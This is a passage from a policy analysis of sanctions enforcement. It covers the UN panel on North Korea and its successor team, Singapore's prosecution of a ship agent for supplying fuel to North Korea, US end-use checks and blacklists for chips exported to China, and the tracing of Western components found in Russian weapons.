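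Publishing violations sometimes led governments to act even without a sanctions designation. After one report described violations in a particular country, a diplomat from its UN mission told the panel in detail what his government was doing about them, and the government then began the necessary procedures at home. The memoir describes this as a rare and model case.

### Russia's veto and the team outside the UN

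The panel's last report, dated 7 March 2024, included 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks, worth about $3 billion, on cryptocurrency companies. Three weeks later, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. China abstained, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*, a Croatian news report. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an article on a website that specialises in North Korea, called the panel's last report thorough and the lack of a successor a loss for anyone who studies sanctions.

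Russia had wanted the Council to put an end date on the sanctions themselves, but Western governments suspected that it was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine and did not want the panel to report on them. Members of the panel had travelled to Kyiv to inspect a North Korean ballistic missile.

The veto ended the monitoring but not the sanctions, which still bind every UN member. The 1718 Committee also survives, but Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, said in its *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) that the committee might still have no chair by its meeting that month.

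In October 2024 eleven states set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. By the autumn of 2026 the team had published three reports, each on one subject. The first, in May 2025, dealt with military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. In it, the MSMT accused Russia of undermining a non-proliferation system that it had once upheld. The second, which the members announced in MSMT's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, covered cyber operations and the North Koreans who take remote computing jobs abroad. The third appeared on 16 September 2026 as MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). (DPRK is short for North Korea's official name.)

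The labour report draws on information from the eleven governments and on open sources. The team concedes that it cannot independently verify everything it takes from the media, but it expresses high confidence in its findings. Before publication, it told 35 countries what it planned to publish about them so they could reply, but it printed only the replies that contained new and substantive information. This practice is less rigorous than the panel's, because readers cannot tell which governments did not reply and which sent an answer that the team thought unhelpful. As an incentive, later publications may favourably mention countries that can show they have investigated or sent workers home.

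By the team's rough estimates, between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad in at least 17 countries, and they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Some newspapers reported only the top of the range, including The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026), which gave the number as around 100,000. More importantly, the team estimates that about 98 per cent of the workers are in China and Russia, which both have a veto in the Security Council.

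### What the team lost and gained

North Korea calls the team illegal. In January 2026, ahead of an American briefing at UN headquarters, North Korea's UN mission said that the eleven states had recklessly set up the team outside the UN system. That objection should not count for much, since North Korea also rejects the UN resolutions and would have rejected any monitor. The team's position outside the UN probably matters more to governments that have no strong feelings about North Korea. A trade ministry in Africa or Southeast Asia could answer the panel as part of its ordinary duties to the UN, but answering the team means helping the United States and ten of its partners, which some ministers will see as taking sides.

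The team also has no Russian or Chinese members to vouch for its findings, which are unlikely to lead to UN designations while Russia sits on the committee. Its members use their own sanctions instead. In October 2026, they and the European Union issued a statement that cited the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

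In return, the team can write about Russia without needing a Russian expert's signature. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called the team's second report one of the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber operations and noted that it drew on intelligence from private companies as well as governments. Even so, the eleven governments urged the Council to re-establish the panel with its previous strength and structure, in a statement issued with the labour report and reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026).

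### Kwek Kee Seng and the tanker Courageous

The UN could not arrest anyone, so a violation led to a trial only if a state prosecuted it. On 23 April 2021 the US Department of Justice announced criminal charges against Kwek Kee Seng, a Singaporean ship agent, for conspiring to evade sanctions on North Korea and to launder money. It alleged he had bought a tanker, the Courageous, to deliver fuel to North Korean ships at sea and to the North Korean port of Nampo. It also announced the seizure of the tanker.

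The Singapore Police Force opened a formal investigation five days later and impounded Kwek's passport the same day. In a short statement, *Investigations Against Kwek Kee Seng* (2021), the police confirmed that they were investigating possible offences under Singapore's United Nations Act and apologised for not saying more. They promised to help the United States "within the ambit of our laws and international obligations". The choice of statute was important because breaking UN sanctions is a crime in Singapore, while evading American sanctions is not in itself a crime there.

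The Singapore Police Force gave a fuller account in November 2022, in *Kwek Under Investigation In Singapore Since April 2021*. The police said they acted on the information in the American press release. On 30 April 2021 they wrote to American law enforcement with information about their own investigation, and on 7 May Singapore sent the same information to several American agencies in a diplomatic note. Several more exchanges followed. The statement does not mention a request to Washington for evidence, though the exchanges may have included one.

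The police issued the second statement after reporters asked about a reward of up to $5 million that the US State Department had offered for information on Kwek. They said that he was in Singapore, that he had been under investigation for eighteen months and that they had his passport. They had also written to their American counterparts on 4 November to seek clarification, given how actively the two sides had been in contact. The reply was fairly sharp for a police press office. The State Department may have been hoping for information about Kwek's accomplices or his money, but an ordinary reader would have assumed that he was on the run and that Singapore was not looking for him.

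In December 2023, prosecutors charged Kwek, the oil broker Justin Low and three companies. Singapore Police Force (2023) lists 17 counts against Kwek. Seven were for supplying about 12,260 tonnes of gasoil, a type of fuel, to North Korea between September and November 2019, through six ship-to-ship transfers and one delivery at Nampo. Others concerned false company documents and the proceeds of crime. Singapore's regulations on North Korea also create a duty to report, and one count was for failing to tell the police about fuel that a different tanker had supplied. Under this duty, someone who knew about a shipment can be charged even if they took no part in it.

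Low pleaded guilty first, and in March 2025 a court sentenced him to 12 months and three weeks in jail, according to The Star's *Singapore oil trader jailed for facilitating commercial fuel export to N. Korea* (2025). Kwek pleaded guilty to five counts. On 7 April 2026 a judge took the other twelve counts into account, sentenced him to 30 months in jail and fined him S$80,000. The Straits Times' *2½ years' jail for man wanted by FBI for facilitating oil supply* puts the value of the gasoil at about US$6.9 million. Kwek kept US$58,600 as a consultant's fee. His lawyer argued that he was an intermediary who took instructions from clients in Taiwan. The judge agreed that he was not the mastermind but found that he had coordinated the ships, payments and records, and had connected everyone involved.

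The court also convicted him of obstructing justice because he had given his phone, which held his WhatsApp messages to the Taiwanese clients, to those clients to keep it from the FBI. The Straits Times says he did this after the FBI offered a reward in April 2021. That date is doubtful, since the American charges came that month and the police were answering questions about the reward as news in November 2022. If he got rid of the phone soon after the charges became public, the announcement that started Singapore's investigation may also have deprived investigators of some of the best evidence.

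Singapore sentenced Kwek nearly five years after the American announcement. That was slow given that he was in Singapore without a passport, though his clients were abroad and much of the evidence must have been too. It was still a better result than Malaysia achieved with SCOPE. Singapore could charge Kwek under its own law, so dual criminality was no obstacle and the police could start work without waiting for a formal request.

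### What a UN designation adds

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. When the Council or its committee designates a company, every state must freeze its assets. When a ship is designated, states may have to keep it out of their ports. Most governments put these duties into their own law, making it a crime for anyone on their territory to help a designated party. Singapore does so through regulations under its United Nations Act, with up to ten years in prison for each offence.

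A pending case in Singapore shows how directly a UN listing can support a criminal charge. In July 2026 Singapore charged a company director with helping a firm to provide flag registration for the Petrel 8, a ship linked to North Korea that the UN committee had banned from ports in 2017. CNA's *Company director charged with helping firm provide flag registration services* (2026) reports that he allegedly registered the ship under the flag of Niue, a small Pacific island state, from May to August 2022. Registering a ship is normally lawful, but if the charge is proved, the UN listing will have made this registration a crime.

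A national designation has no such effect abroad. The US Treasury put Kwek and two of his companies on its sanctions list in October 2022. Foreign banks tend to avoid anyone on that list because they fear losing access to dollars, but the listing did not make it illegal in Singapore to do business with Kwek. He went to jail without any UN designation, because the Council had banned the trade in fuel and not just dealings with particular people.

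Governments do not always enforce the UN rules that bind them. China and Russia both voted for the 2017 resolutions that required states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, and they now host nearly all of those workers. But when a government is willing to act, a UN rule means that the state requesting help does not have to argue about whose law applies. A company that sent an AI server from Singapore to North Korea would break the UN's ban on supplying machinery and electrical equipment, and the police could investigate it under the same Act they used against Kwek. No Security Council resolution bans sending the same server to China, and China could veto one. A government that wants Singapore to investigate that shipment has to find another offence, such as lying to the seller or to customs.

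## American end-use checks in China and the use of blacklists

The United States has no UN ban to rely on, so it has to enforce its own rules on AI chips in China. American officers visit Chinese companies to look for the goods those companies bought, but only when the Chinese government lets them. In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for these visits and began threatening to blacklist companies it could not check. Chinese officials soon allowed many more visits.

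### How BIS arranges a visit

A BIS specialist uses export records, licence files and intelligence reports to pick a shipment to check. The specialist then tries to get the invoice, the air waybill and a technical description from the exporter, so that the visiting officer knows what to look for. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains that the letter requesting the visit identifies the transactions being checked, so the company knows in advance which goods the officer wants to see.

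In China, BIS needs the Ministry of Commerce to schedule end-use visits. The two governments agreed on procedures in an exchange of letters in April 2004. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) presents the agreement as a bargain in which China would cooperate on visits and could expect to buy more American high technology, but it does not set out the procedures. For some licence applications, the Chinese buyer must also obtain an end-user statement from the ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The same ministry can therefore vouch for a buyer before export and later decide when American officers may check the buyer's claims.

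After the visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings, defined in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). "Favorable" means the company is using the goods as American rules allow. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a breach, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company was not at its address or could not account for the goods. BIS also cannot verify a company if the host government never schedules the visit.

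### Sixty days, then sixty more

By 2022 the arrangement with China had largely broken down. Kevin Kurland, a BIS enforcement official, later said the Chinese government had not allowed a check in over two years, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). He may have exaggerated slightly, since on 7 October 2022 BIS removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because it had verified them, which would have been difficult without visits.

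The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), which removed them, also added 31 Chinese parties to the list, including three universities and the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. On the same day, BIS issued a policy memorandum that set two deadlines for cases where a foreign government prevents a check.

The first period starts when BIS asks for the check. If the host government has not let it happen within 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. That listing starts a second 60-day period, according to JD Supra. If officers still cannot complete the check, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on the day of the memorandum, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified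 and Entity Lists*. Their governments therefore had until early December.

Being put on the Unverified List is an inconvenience for a company. Its suppliers can no longer use licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without applying for a licence, and they need a signed statement from the company before shipping goods that require no licence. The Entity List is more severe and can cut a company off from American technology altogether, because BIS usually refuses the licences its suppliers would need.

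### How China and Russia responded

Within weeks, Chinese companies on the Unverified List were contacting American officials to arrange checks, Pan, a South China Morning Post reporter, wrote in November 2022. In early December the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, described a "change in attitude" at the Chinese commerce ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Later that month BIS removed 27 parties, most of them apparently Chinese, from the list after verifying them. It removed more Chinese companies in August 2023.

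Kurland said BIS had completed over 130 end-use checks in China in the year after the announcement. Caixin Global (2024) reported that another official gave a similar figure to lawyers. Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

The deadlines were the same for both countries, but Russian companies had much less to lose. BIS had been refusing licences for sensitive goods going to Russia since February 2022, so being added to the Entity List would have changed little for them. Chinese companies that still bought American components had a strong reason to press their government to schedule the visits, which is probably why the deadline worked in China.

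China's border restrictions covered most of the period without checks, and the country began lifting its pandemic rules in December 2022, so some of the 130 visits might have taken place even without the new policy. However, companies were already asking for checks in November, before China reopened. The new policy probably started the change, and reopening made it easier to continue the checks.

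The number of visits is also a poor measure of how much diversion they uncovered. In a 2023 report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said BIS could not conduct meaningful checks in China and should renegotiate the agreement or restrict exports further, according to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach*. This concern seems fair for AI servers. A company that knows the date of a visit could borrow servers of the right model, and an officer who counted them without comparing serial numbers might not notice.

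Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023) covers a late August 2023 visit to Beijing in which American officials explained how they expected end-use checks to work and rejected Chinese requests to ease controls on advanced technology. The visit also produced a commitment to communicate through a working group on export control enforcement. By then, China was allowing end-use visits but still opposed the export controls.

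### More officers and incomplete files

BIS carries out far more end-use checks than it did in 2022, when it made more than 1,100 in over 50 countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). An amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) puts the fiscal year 2024 total at over 1,400. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after delivery.

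For most of this time, BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad. In June 2025 its new head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress he wanted to increase the number from 12 to 30, Axios (2025) reported. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking for money to raise that to 65, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026).

Officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks in fiscal year 2025. The 12 officers averaged roughly 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days, and that time also had to cover travel and paperwork. At that pace, they could hardly examine a large data centre rack by rack.

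The inspector general's audit of how BIS handled the results covers 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. These checks were mainly about diversion to Russia and Belarus, so the figures may not apply to China. Officers rated 544 of them favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS argues that this proves the checks work, since almost 20 per cent found a problem.

The auditors examined 157 of the checks, including all the unfavorable and unverified ones. In 111 cases, the bureau's case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. When the auditors asked, staff found documents elsewhere for 79 of these, but for seven checks they found nothing, not even the officer's trip report. Specialists sometimes left out photographs and emails when they sent a check to the supervisor who decided the final rating.

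These gaps matter when another government asks what BIS found. Police in Singapore or Taiwan could start their own inquiry with a dated photograph of an empty rack, the officer's report and the shipping papers, but they could do very little with only a rating in a database.

BIS was also slow to act on failed checks. Only eight of the 94 unverified checks led BIS to put a company on the Unverified List, and staff admitted they should have nominated companies in another 19 cases. In one of these, a company supposedly in Hong Kong did not answer the request and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. Foreign banks and customs officers therefore can't conclude from a company's absence from the list that it passed a check, or that BIS ever tried to make one.

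### What a listing proves

Officials can put a company on the Unverified List even if it has done nothing wrong. To put it on the Entity List, they need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies are on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed.

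BIS can blacklist a company without first taking the evidence to a judge or inviting public comment. Officials need specific facts, not just a general suspicion of Chinese technology companies, but the facts need not show that anyone broke a law. Under a rule in force since October 2022, the facts may concern the host government's conduct. The rule states that a company can pose a significant risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control", including a government that keeps blocking checks.

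A listing is poor evidence that a company diverted anything, but it does show that several American departments considered information about the company and that most found it sufficient. Another government could reasonably treat the listing as a lead and ask for the facts behind it, though American confidentiality rules may limit the answer.

Decisions about whom to list, and when, can also be political. BIS says it added 142 entities to the Entity List in 2025, but Legis1, a small outlet that covers Congress, reported that lawmakers at a July 2026 hearing were frustrated that the list had stalled. A government that waits for the United States to list a company before investigating it may wait a long time for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

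### Taiwan's list and Malaysia's promise

American listings have more legal force abroad when another government adopts them. The United States put Huawei, which designs AI chips, on its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in 2020. On 10 June 2025 Taiwan added both to its own control list. Taiwanese companies now need government approval before they ship anything to either company, according to Fortune (2025).

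Taiwan's economy ministry confirmed the addition of Huawei and SMIC a few days later, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025). They were among 601 new names that brought the list to 10,844. Officials said they had drawn mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

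Taiwan's listing of Huawei helps investigators because a Taiwanese exporter who supplies the company without approval breaks Taiwan's own rules. But copying a name from another country's list adds no evidence. If Taiwan relied on the American listing, a third government that finds the company on both lists still has only one finding, and has probably not seen the file behind it.

Malaysia made a broader promise in its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, signed in October 2025. According to Hector (2025), a critical post on a Malaysian blog, Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US". It also requires Malaysia to help restrict its nationals' dealings with parties on the Entity List and the Treasury's main sanctions list. Yin (2025) warns in *Malaysia’s Trump Tariff Deal Part II* that the agreement could reduce Malaysia's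 freedom to set its own policies.

It is unclear whether the promise still applies. The US Trade Representative's fact sheet *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* calls the agreement legally binding. But on 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs at the centre of the deal. On 15 March Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the agreement was "null and void", not just on hold, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026).

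A few days later, an American official said that Malaysia had not told Washington it was withdrawing (The Diplomat, *Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal*, 2026). RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, noted that neither side had produced a written notice ending the agreement. Neither government seems to have settled the question since. BIS's annual report, which mentions a March 2026 indictment, still says that such agreements require partners to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement.

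American officials asking Malaysia for help would be unwise to rely on Article 5.2, because even if the agreement is in force, Malaysian courts generally can't punish anyone for breaching a treaty without a domestic law. Malaysia's own permit requirement for American AI chips is a better basis for a request.

### China's objection

China's government regards the American lists as illegal unilateral sanctions and calls their use abroad "long-arm jurisdiction". It argues that a state may make rules for its own territory and companies, but has no authority over a sale between two foreign companies in a third country. American rules do apply to such sales, covering American goods that a buyer in Singapore sends on to China and some goods made entirely outside the United States with American technology. China also argues that the rules are meant to hold back its economy, and it called the 2022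 chip controls "bullying".

BIS replies that it cannot keep American exports from reaching military or other prohibited users if it cannot find out where they went, and that a government that deliberately prevents a check is harming American security. On this view, the United States is deciding who may receive its technology, and a foreign company that dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere.

The reply is fairly convincing for goods shipped from the United States, particularly because China agreed to end-use visits in 2004. It is weaker for a product made in one foreign country and sold in another, whose only American connection may be the software or machinery used to make it. It also does not address the complaint of a company that would have welcomed a visit but was put on the Entity List because its government refused one.

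The United States has since extended the threat to other governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. It also warns that countries which "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the American system, and that foreign companies involved could be added to the Entity List.

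The 2022 policy set the Chinese ministry a specific task and a deadline, and a company could get off the Unverified List by passing a check. "Tolerating evasion" is a much vaguer standard, and a government in Southeast Asia may find it hard to tell how many inspections or prosecutions would be enough. This threat will therefore probably be less effective unless American officials attach it to specific requests.

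## Tracing foreign parts in Russian weapons

American officers need China's permission to look for goods exported there. Investigators in Ukraine can examine Western chips without asking China or Russia, because the chips arrive in Russian missiles and drones. But they need sales records from companies in several other countries to find out how Russia got the chips.

### From the wreckage to the sales record

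Much of the published tracing comes from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. Its investigators photograph every item they examine and record the date and place, according to CAR's *Field Work*. A part that might be used in court also needs a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled it since it came out of the wreckage. Without this record, a defendant could claim that somebody swapped the part.

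The investigators also copy the markings on the parts, which usually include the maker's logo, a part number, and codes for the date and production lot. The date can show that a part did not come from old stock. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report written with CAR, describes a drone recovered on 22 April 2023 that contained a voltage converter made between 9 and 15 January of that year. The logo is less reliable, since manufacturers have confirmed that some parts are counterfeit.

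Conflict Armament Research (CAR) then sends the maker a trace request to find out when and where the item left authorised hands and how an unauthorised user got it, according to its *A Case For Tracing*. The maker looks up the lot in its sales records, which usually lead to a distributor, and CAR asks the distributor who bought the parts. CAR follows the chain of sales until it reaches the last known buyer. A single chain rarely proves much, so CAR compares the answers for many different parts. Hundreds of chains have led to a handful of large distributors.

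Nobody has to answer CAR's requests, as was also true of the letters sent by the UN panel on North Korea. By February 2024, CAR had made more than 1,000 requests about weapons in Ukraine and received more than 350 replies, according to Spleeters (2024) in *Testimony before the United States Senate*. Spleeters, CAR's deputy director of operations, described obstacles such as missing sales records, confidentiality clauses, and manufacturers that do not require distributors to report their buyers.

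According to Defense One (2024), a Senate report that September criticised Intel, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices for late, unhelpful or missing replies. The chip designer AMD said it had answered all of the dozens of requests it received, except where someone had covered or scratched out the markings (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). AMD also said that its chips in Russian weapons were typically five to 15 years old. The original sale of such a chip may have been legal, and the sales record may no longer exist.

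Most of this gives prosecutors only leads, though police can use it to work out whose records to get. Ukraine also works directly with foreign investigators. It has given the US Defense Department's inspector general photographs, serial numbers and manufacturers' names for parts from Russian drones, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine provides evidence of Western tech in Russian weapons*. In an interview for The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond*, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's presidential envoy for sanctions policy, says that cooperation with Ukraine's security service helped the FBI shut down "quite a number of the supplies".

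### Two parts in a North Korean missile

In 2024 CAR examined the navigation systems of three North Korean ballistic missiles used against Ukraine. Two of the components came from a company in the European Union that CAR does not name. The company made one in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and each was in transit about a month later. The company told CAR that its records showed it had legally exported these components in several consignments to a distributor in Hong Kong. Further tracing identified three wholesalers in mainland China as the reported customers.

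CAR did not trace the components from the wholesalers to the North Korean factory that assembled the missile. It did find that one wholesaler had taken part in trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009, and that former North Korean leader Kim Jong-il had reportedly visited the company. Another wholesaler was a customer for the components found in both March and September. These are good reasons to look at both companies, but they don't prove that either one sold to North Korea. The second wholesaler may simply buy a lot of electronics.

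Police with a search warrant could check three sales ledgers fairly quickly, but only China's police could get a warrant. A government asking them to do this could at least cite the UN sanctions on North Korea, but it could not cite those sanctions for parts in weapons that Russia made itself.

A second trace ended at a similar point. In 2025 a Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed drone, came down in Ukraine without exploding, and military intelligence officers took it apart. They found a sensor that the Austrian company ams-OSRAM had made in 2024, well after the EU restricted such exports. The company told journalists it had delivered the sensor to a firm in Hong Kong in July 2024. From there it went to a company in China that ams-OSRAM considered the end user, under a contract that prohibited military use.

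The sensor was inside a servo drive, a motor unit that moves parts of the drone. Leaked Russian customs records show no deliveries of ams-OSRAM products after early 2024, so The Kyiv Independent concludes that the sensor probably reached Russia inside a Chinese-made device. If so, the Austrian company's paperwork may have been accurate, since a Chinese factory did use the sensor. A European government would then have to ask China about the sale of a Chinese motor, which is a much harder request.

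### Fifty customs codes

The wreckage also helped governments decide which goods to look for in trade statistics. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up a shared list of high-priority goods that Russia wants for its weapons. The American version, BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), contains 50 six-digit codes from the Harmonized System, which almost all customs services use to classify goods. The four codes in the top tier cover integrated circuits. The lower tiers include capacitors, ball bearings and computer-controlled lathes.

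The list seems well chosen. CAR compared it with parts from three kinds of weapon and found that more than 90 per cent of them were on it. The European Commission (2023) intended the list for exporters and for customs agencies in partner countries. The UK government (2023) later published translations into Russian, Turkish, Kazakh, Uzbek, Armenian, Georgian and Mandarin.

Because countries use the same customs codes, an official can compare their trade figures. If EU exports of machine tools to a small country suddenly rise, and that country's exports of machine tools to Russia rise too, somebody is probably re-exporting them. The official can notice this without seeing any company's files and can show the figures to the other government without exposing an informant. But national totals do not show which traders were involved or prove that the same machines made both journeys. They also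 miss goods that traders declare under the wrong code.

### The envoy's visits

The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, takes this kind of evidence to other governments. He has spent much of his time in Central Asia, the Caucasus, Turkey, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Southeast Asia, sometimes travelling with American and British officials, according to The Kyiv Independent's *The EU should, can, and will hold the line on Russia*. No UN resolution obliges these governments to help him. He has only diplomatic tools and cannot offer money, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026), as reported in The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow*.

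On 26 February 2026, EU sanctions envoy O'Sullivan visited Kyrgyzstan, which is in a customs union with Russia. He told the central bank and economic ministries that the EU wanted them to stop traders from using the country to evade its sanctions, but was not asking Kyrgyzstan to adopt the sanctions itself. About 80 goods were under scrutiny, and Russia uses roughly 50 of them in military equipment, according to RFE/RL's *EU Sanctions Envoy Visits Bishkek Amid Concerns Over Russian Circumvention*. He argued that stopping this trade would cost Kyrgyzstan little because the trade "does not represent economic interest" for the country.

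According to an EU draft seen by RFE/RL, exports of certain high-risk goods to Kyrgyzstan in the first ten months of 2025 were nearly 800 per cent above their pre-invasion level, and Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia had risen by about 1,200 per cent. RFE/RL applies these percentages to machine tools and radio equipment, but bne IntelliNews' *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia* applies them to dual-use goods generally. Neither gives the amounts, which may have been tiny before the war. Even so, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for both to rise so sharply.

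Kyrgyz officials listed the steps they were already taking and worried about the economic effects of EU measures. In April the EU first used its anti-circumvention tool, which it had created in 2023 for use as a last resort. Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026) reports that the EU banned exports to Kyrgyzstan of machining centres and a broad category of communications equipment that includes routers, identifying both by customs code. The ban applied to every buyer in Kyrgyzstan, although 24.kg reported that O'Sullivan had said during his visit that the EU imposes sanctions on companies and banks, not countries.

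O'Sullivan was much more positive about Kazakhstan. In Bishkek, he said it had taken "significant measures" against the transit of military goods, and on his fifth visit to Kazakhstan, in March 2026, he praised its "generally good cooperation". The Astana Times' *EU Sanctions Envoy Briefs Kazakh Journalists on Fifth Visit* (2026) reported that he discussed battlefield goods with the deputy prime minister and asked the authorities to keep their banks alert to Russian attempts to open new payment channels.

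The auditors, however, found that EU trade in selected high-priority goods with Armenia, Kazakhstan and Turkey had risen alongside those countries' trade with Russia and Belarus. Their main audit period ended in 2025, so their figures don't cover what happened after the envoy's two 2026 visits or the Kyrgyz ban. O'Sullivan says the EU treats countries differently because of their trade flows, not for political reasons. That may be true, but the EU also trades nearly €45 billion of goods a year with Kazakhstan and had far more to lose from a dispute with it than from one with Kyrgyzstan.

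### Listing Chinese companies

O'Sullivan says he regularly raises the subject with China at the highest level, and that Chinese officials tell him they do not think they are doing anything wrong. He gives this as the reason the EU has to act on its own against Chinese companies and banks, according to Digi24's *Avertisment de la Bruxelles*, a Romanian report of a Euronews interview.

The EU's 20th sanctions package, adopted in April 2026, named 56 companies involved in making military equipment for Russia's war. Many were Chinese, and the EU accused them of supplying components for weapons such as drones. China responded by cutting off seven European defence companies from Chinese-made goods. O'Sullivan said he expects China to answer each new measure with a similar one.

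Kyrgyzstan reacted differently when the EU listed two of its banks in an earlier package. Its officials discussed a joint action plan with O'Sullivan, and the EU sent proposals for technical cooperation that could get the banks off the list, according to mts.kg's *Kyrgyzstan and the European Union Held Talks on Sanctions*. Kyrgyzstan has good reason to negotiate because it is a small country whose banks need European partners, while China can retaliate. Alex Prezanti, a sanctions lawyer, told journalists that the EU probably won't use its country-wide export ban against China because that would amount to a trade war.

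Like a US Treasury listing, an EU listing does not bind other governments or give anyone access to the company's records. It is also easy to evade. The Russian electronics firm Morion was under both US and EU sanctions when CAR found it still importing parts through a company in China, which the United States had sanctioned but the EU had not. A sanctioned intermediary is also easy to replace in Hong Kong, where a company does not need a physical office.

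The trade is also spread across many sellers. CyNews' *Made in the EU, Dropped on Kyiv* counts 672 shipments of sanctioned European-made components to Russia between January 2024 and March 2025, from 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong. With an average of about four shipments per company, adding one small trader to a sanctions list would achieve very little, though adding one of the large distributors that CAR keeps encountering might achieve much more. The EU was still expanding its list in October 2026, adding three people and nine entities for importing sanctioned goods and other circumvention, according to the Council of the EU's *Closing loopholes* (2026).

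Officials may also be missing useful leads. The auditors found that the Commission had passed on only 10 per cent of 2,600 whistleblower reports to national authorities or the EU's diplomatic service. Many anonymous tips are probably worthless, but national authorities do not have to report back to the Commission on those it passes to them.

### Did fewer parts reach Russia?

Total EU trade with Russia is more than 75 per cent below its pre-war level, and the European Court of Auditors concluded that sanctions had largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most. Russia also pays more for the dual-use goods it gets from elsewhere.

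Much of the supply moved to China. The Russian maker of a satellite navigation unit found in several missiles stopped importing from Europe immediately after February 2022 and bought much more from a company in China. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, cites reports that more than 90 per cent of Russia's sanctioned technology now comes through China, up from 80 per cent a year earlier, after an EU crackdown on other routes. These percentages don't show whether the total fell. If it had stayed the same, the other routes would have shrunk by half while China's grew by an eighth, which would mean that pressure on smaller countries worked but Russia lost little by it.

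In the wreckage of a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile built in the spring of 2024, 29 per cent of the parts dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 per cent of those dated 2023. This suggests Russia replaced foreign parts, but delay may explain some of the change. Foreign chips that pass through several traders may take longer to reach the factory, so a missile built in 2024 would contain fewer recent foreign chips even if the supply had not changed.

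Russian drones still depend heavily on imported parts. CAR could identify the brand of more than 1,400 parts from 20 Shahed-type drones documented between 2022 and 2024, and all but 15 were foreign. A Geran-2 that Ukraine examined in 2025 had 294 foreign parts. Russia was making about 3,000 of these drones a month by the end of that year, according to Ukrainian air force figures, so the sanctions had not cut off the supply of parts.

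### Servers are easier to identify but harder to find

Some of the parts in the wreckage are AI hardware. Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, in a drone shot down in June 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). It also reported finding another in a new Russian cruise missile, according to TechRadar. Investigators can trace these computers like any other component.

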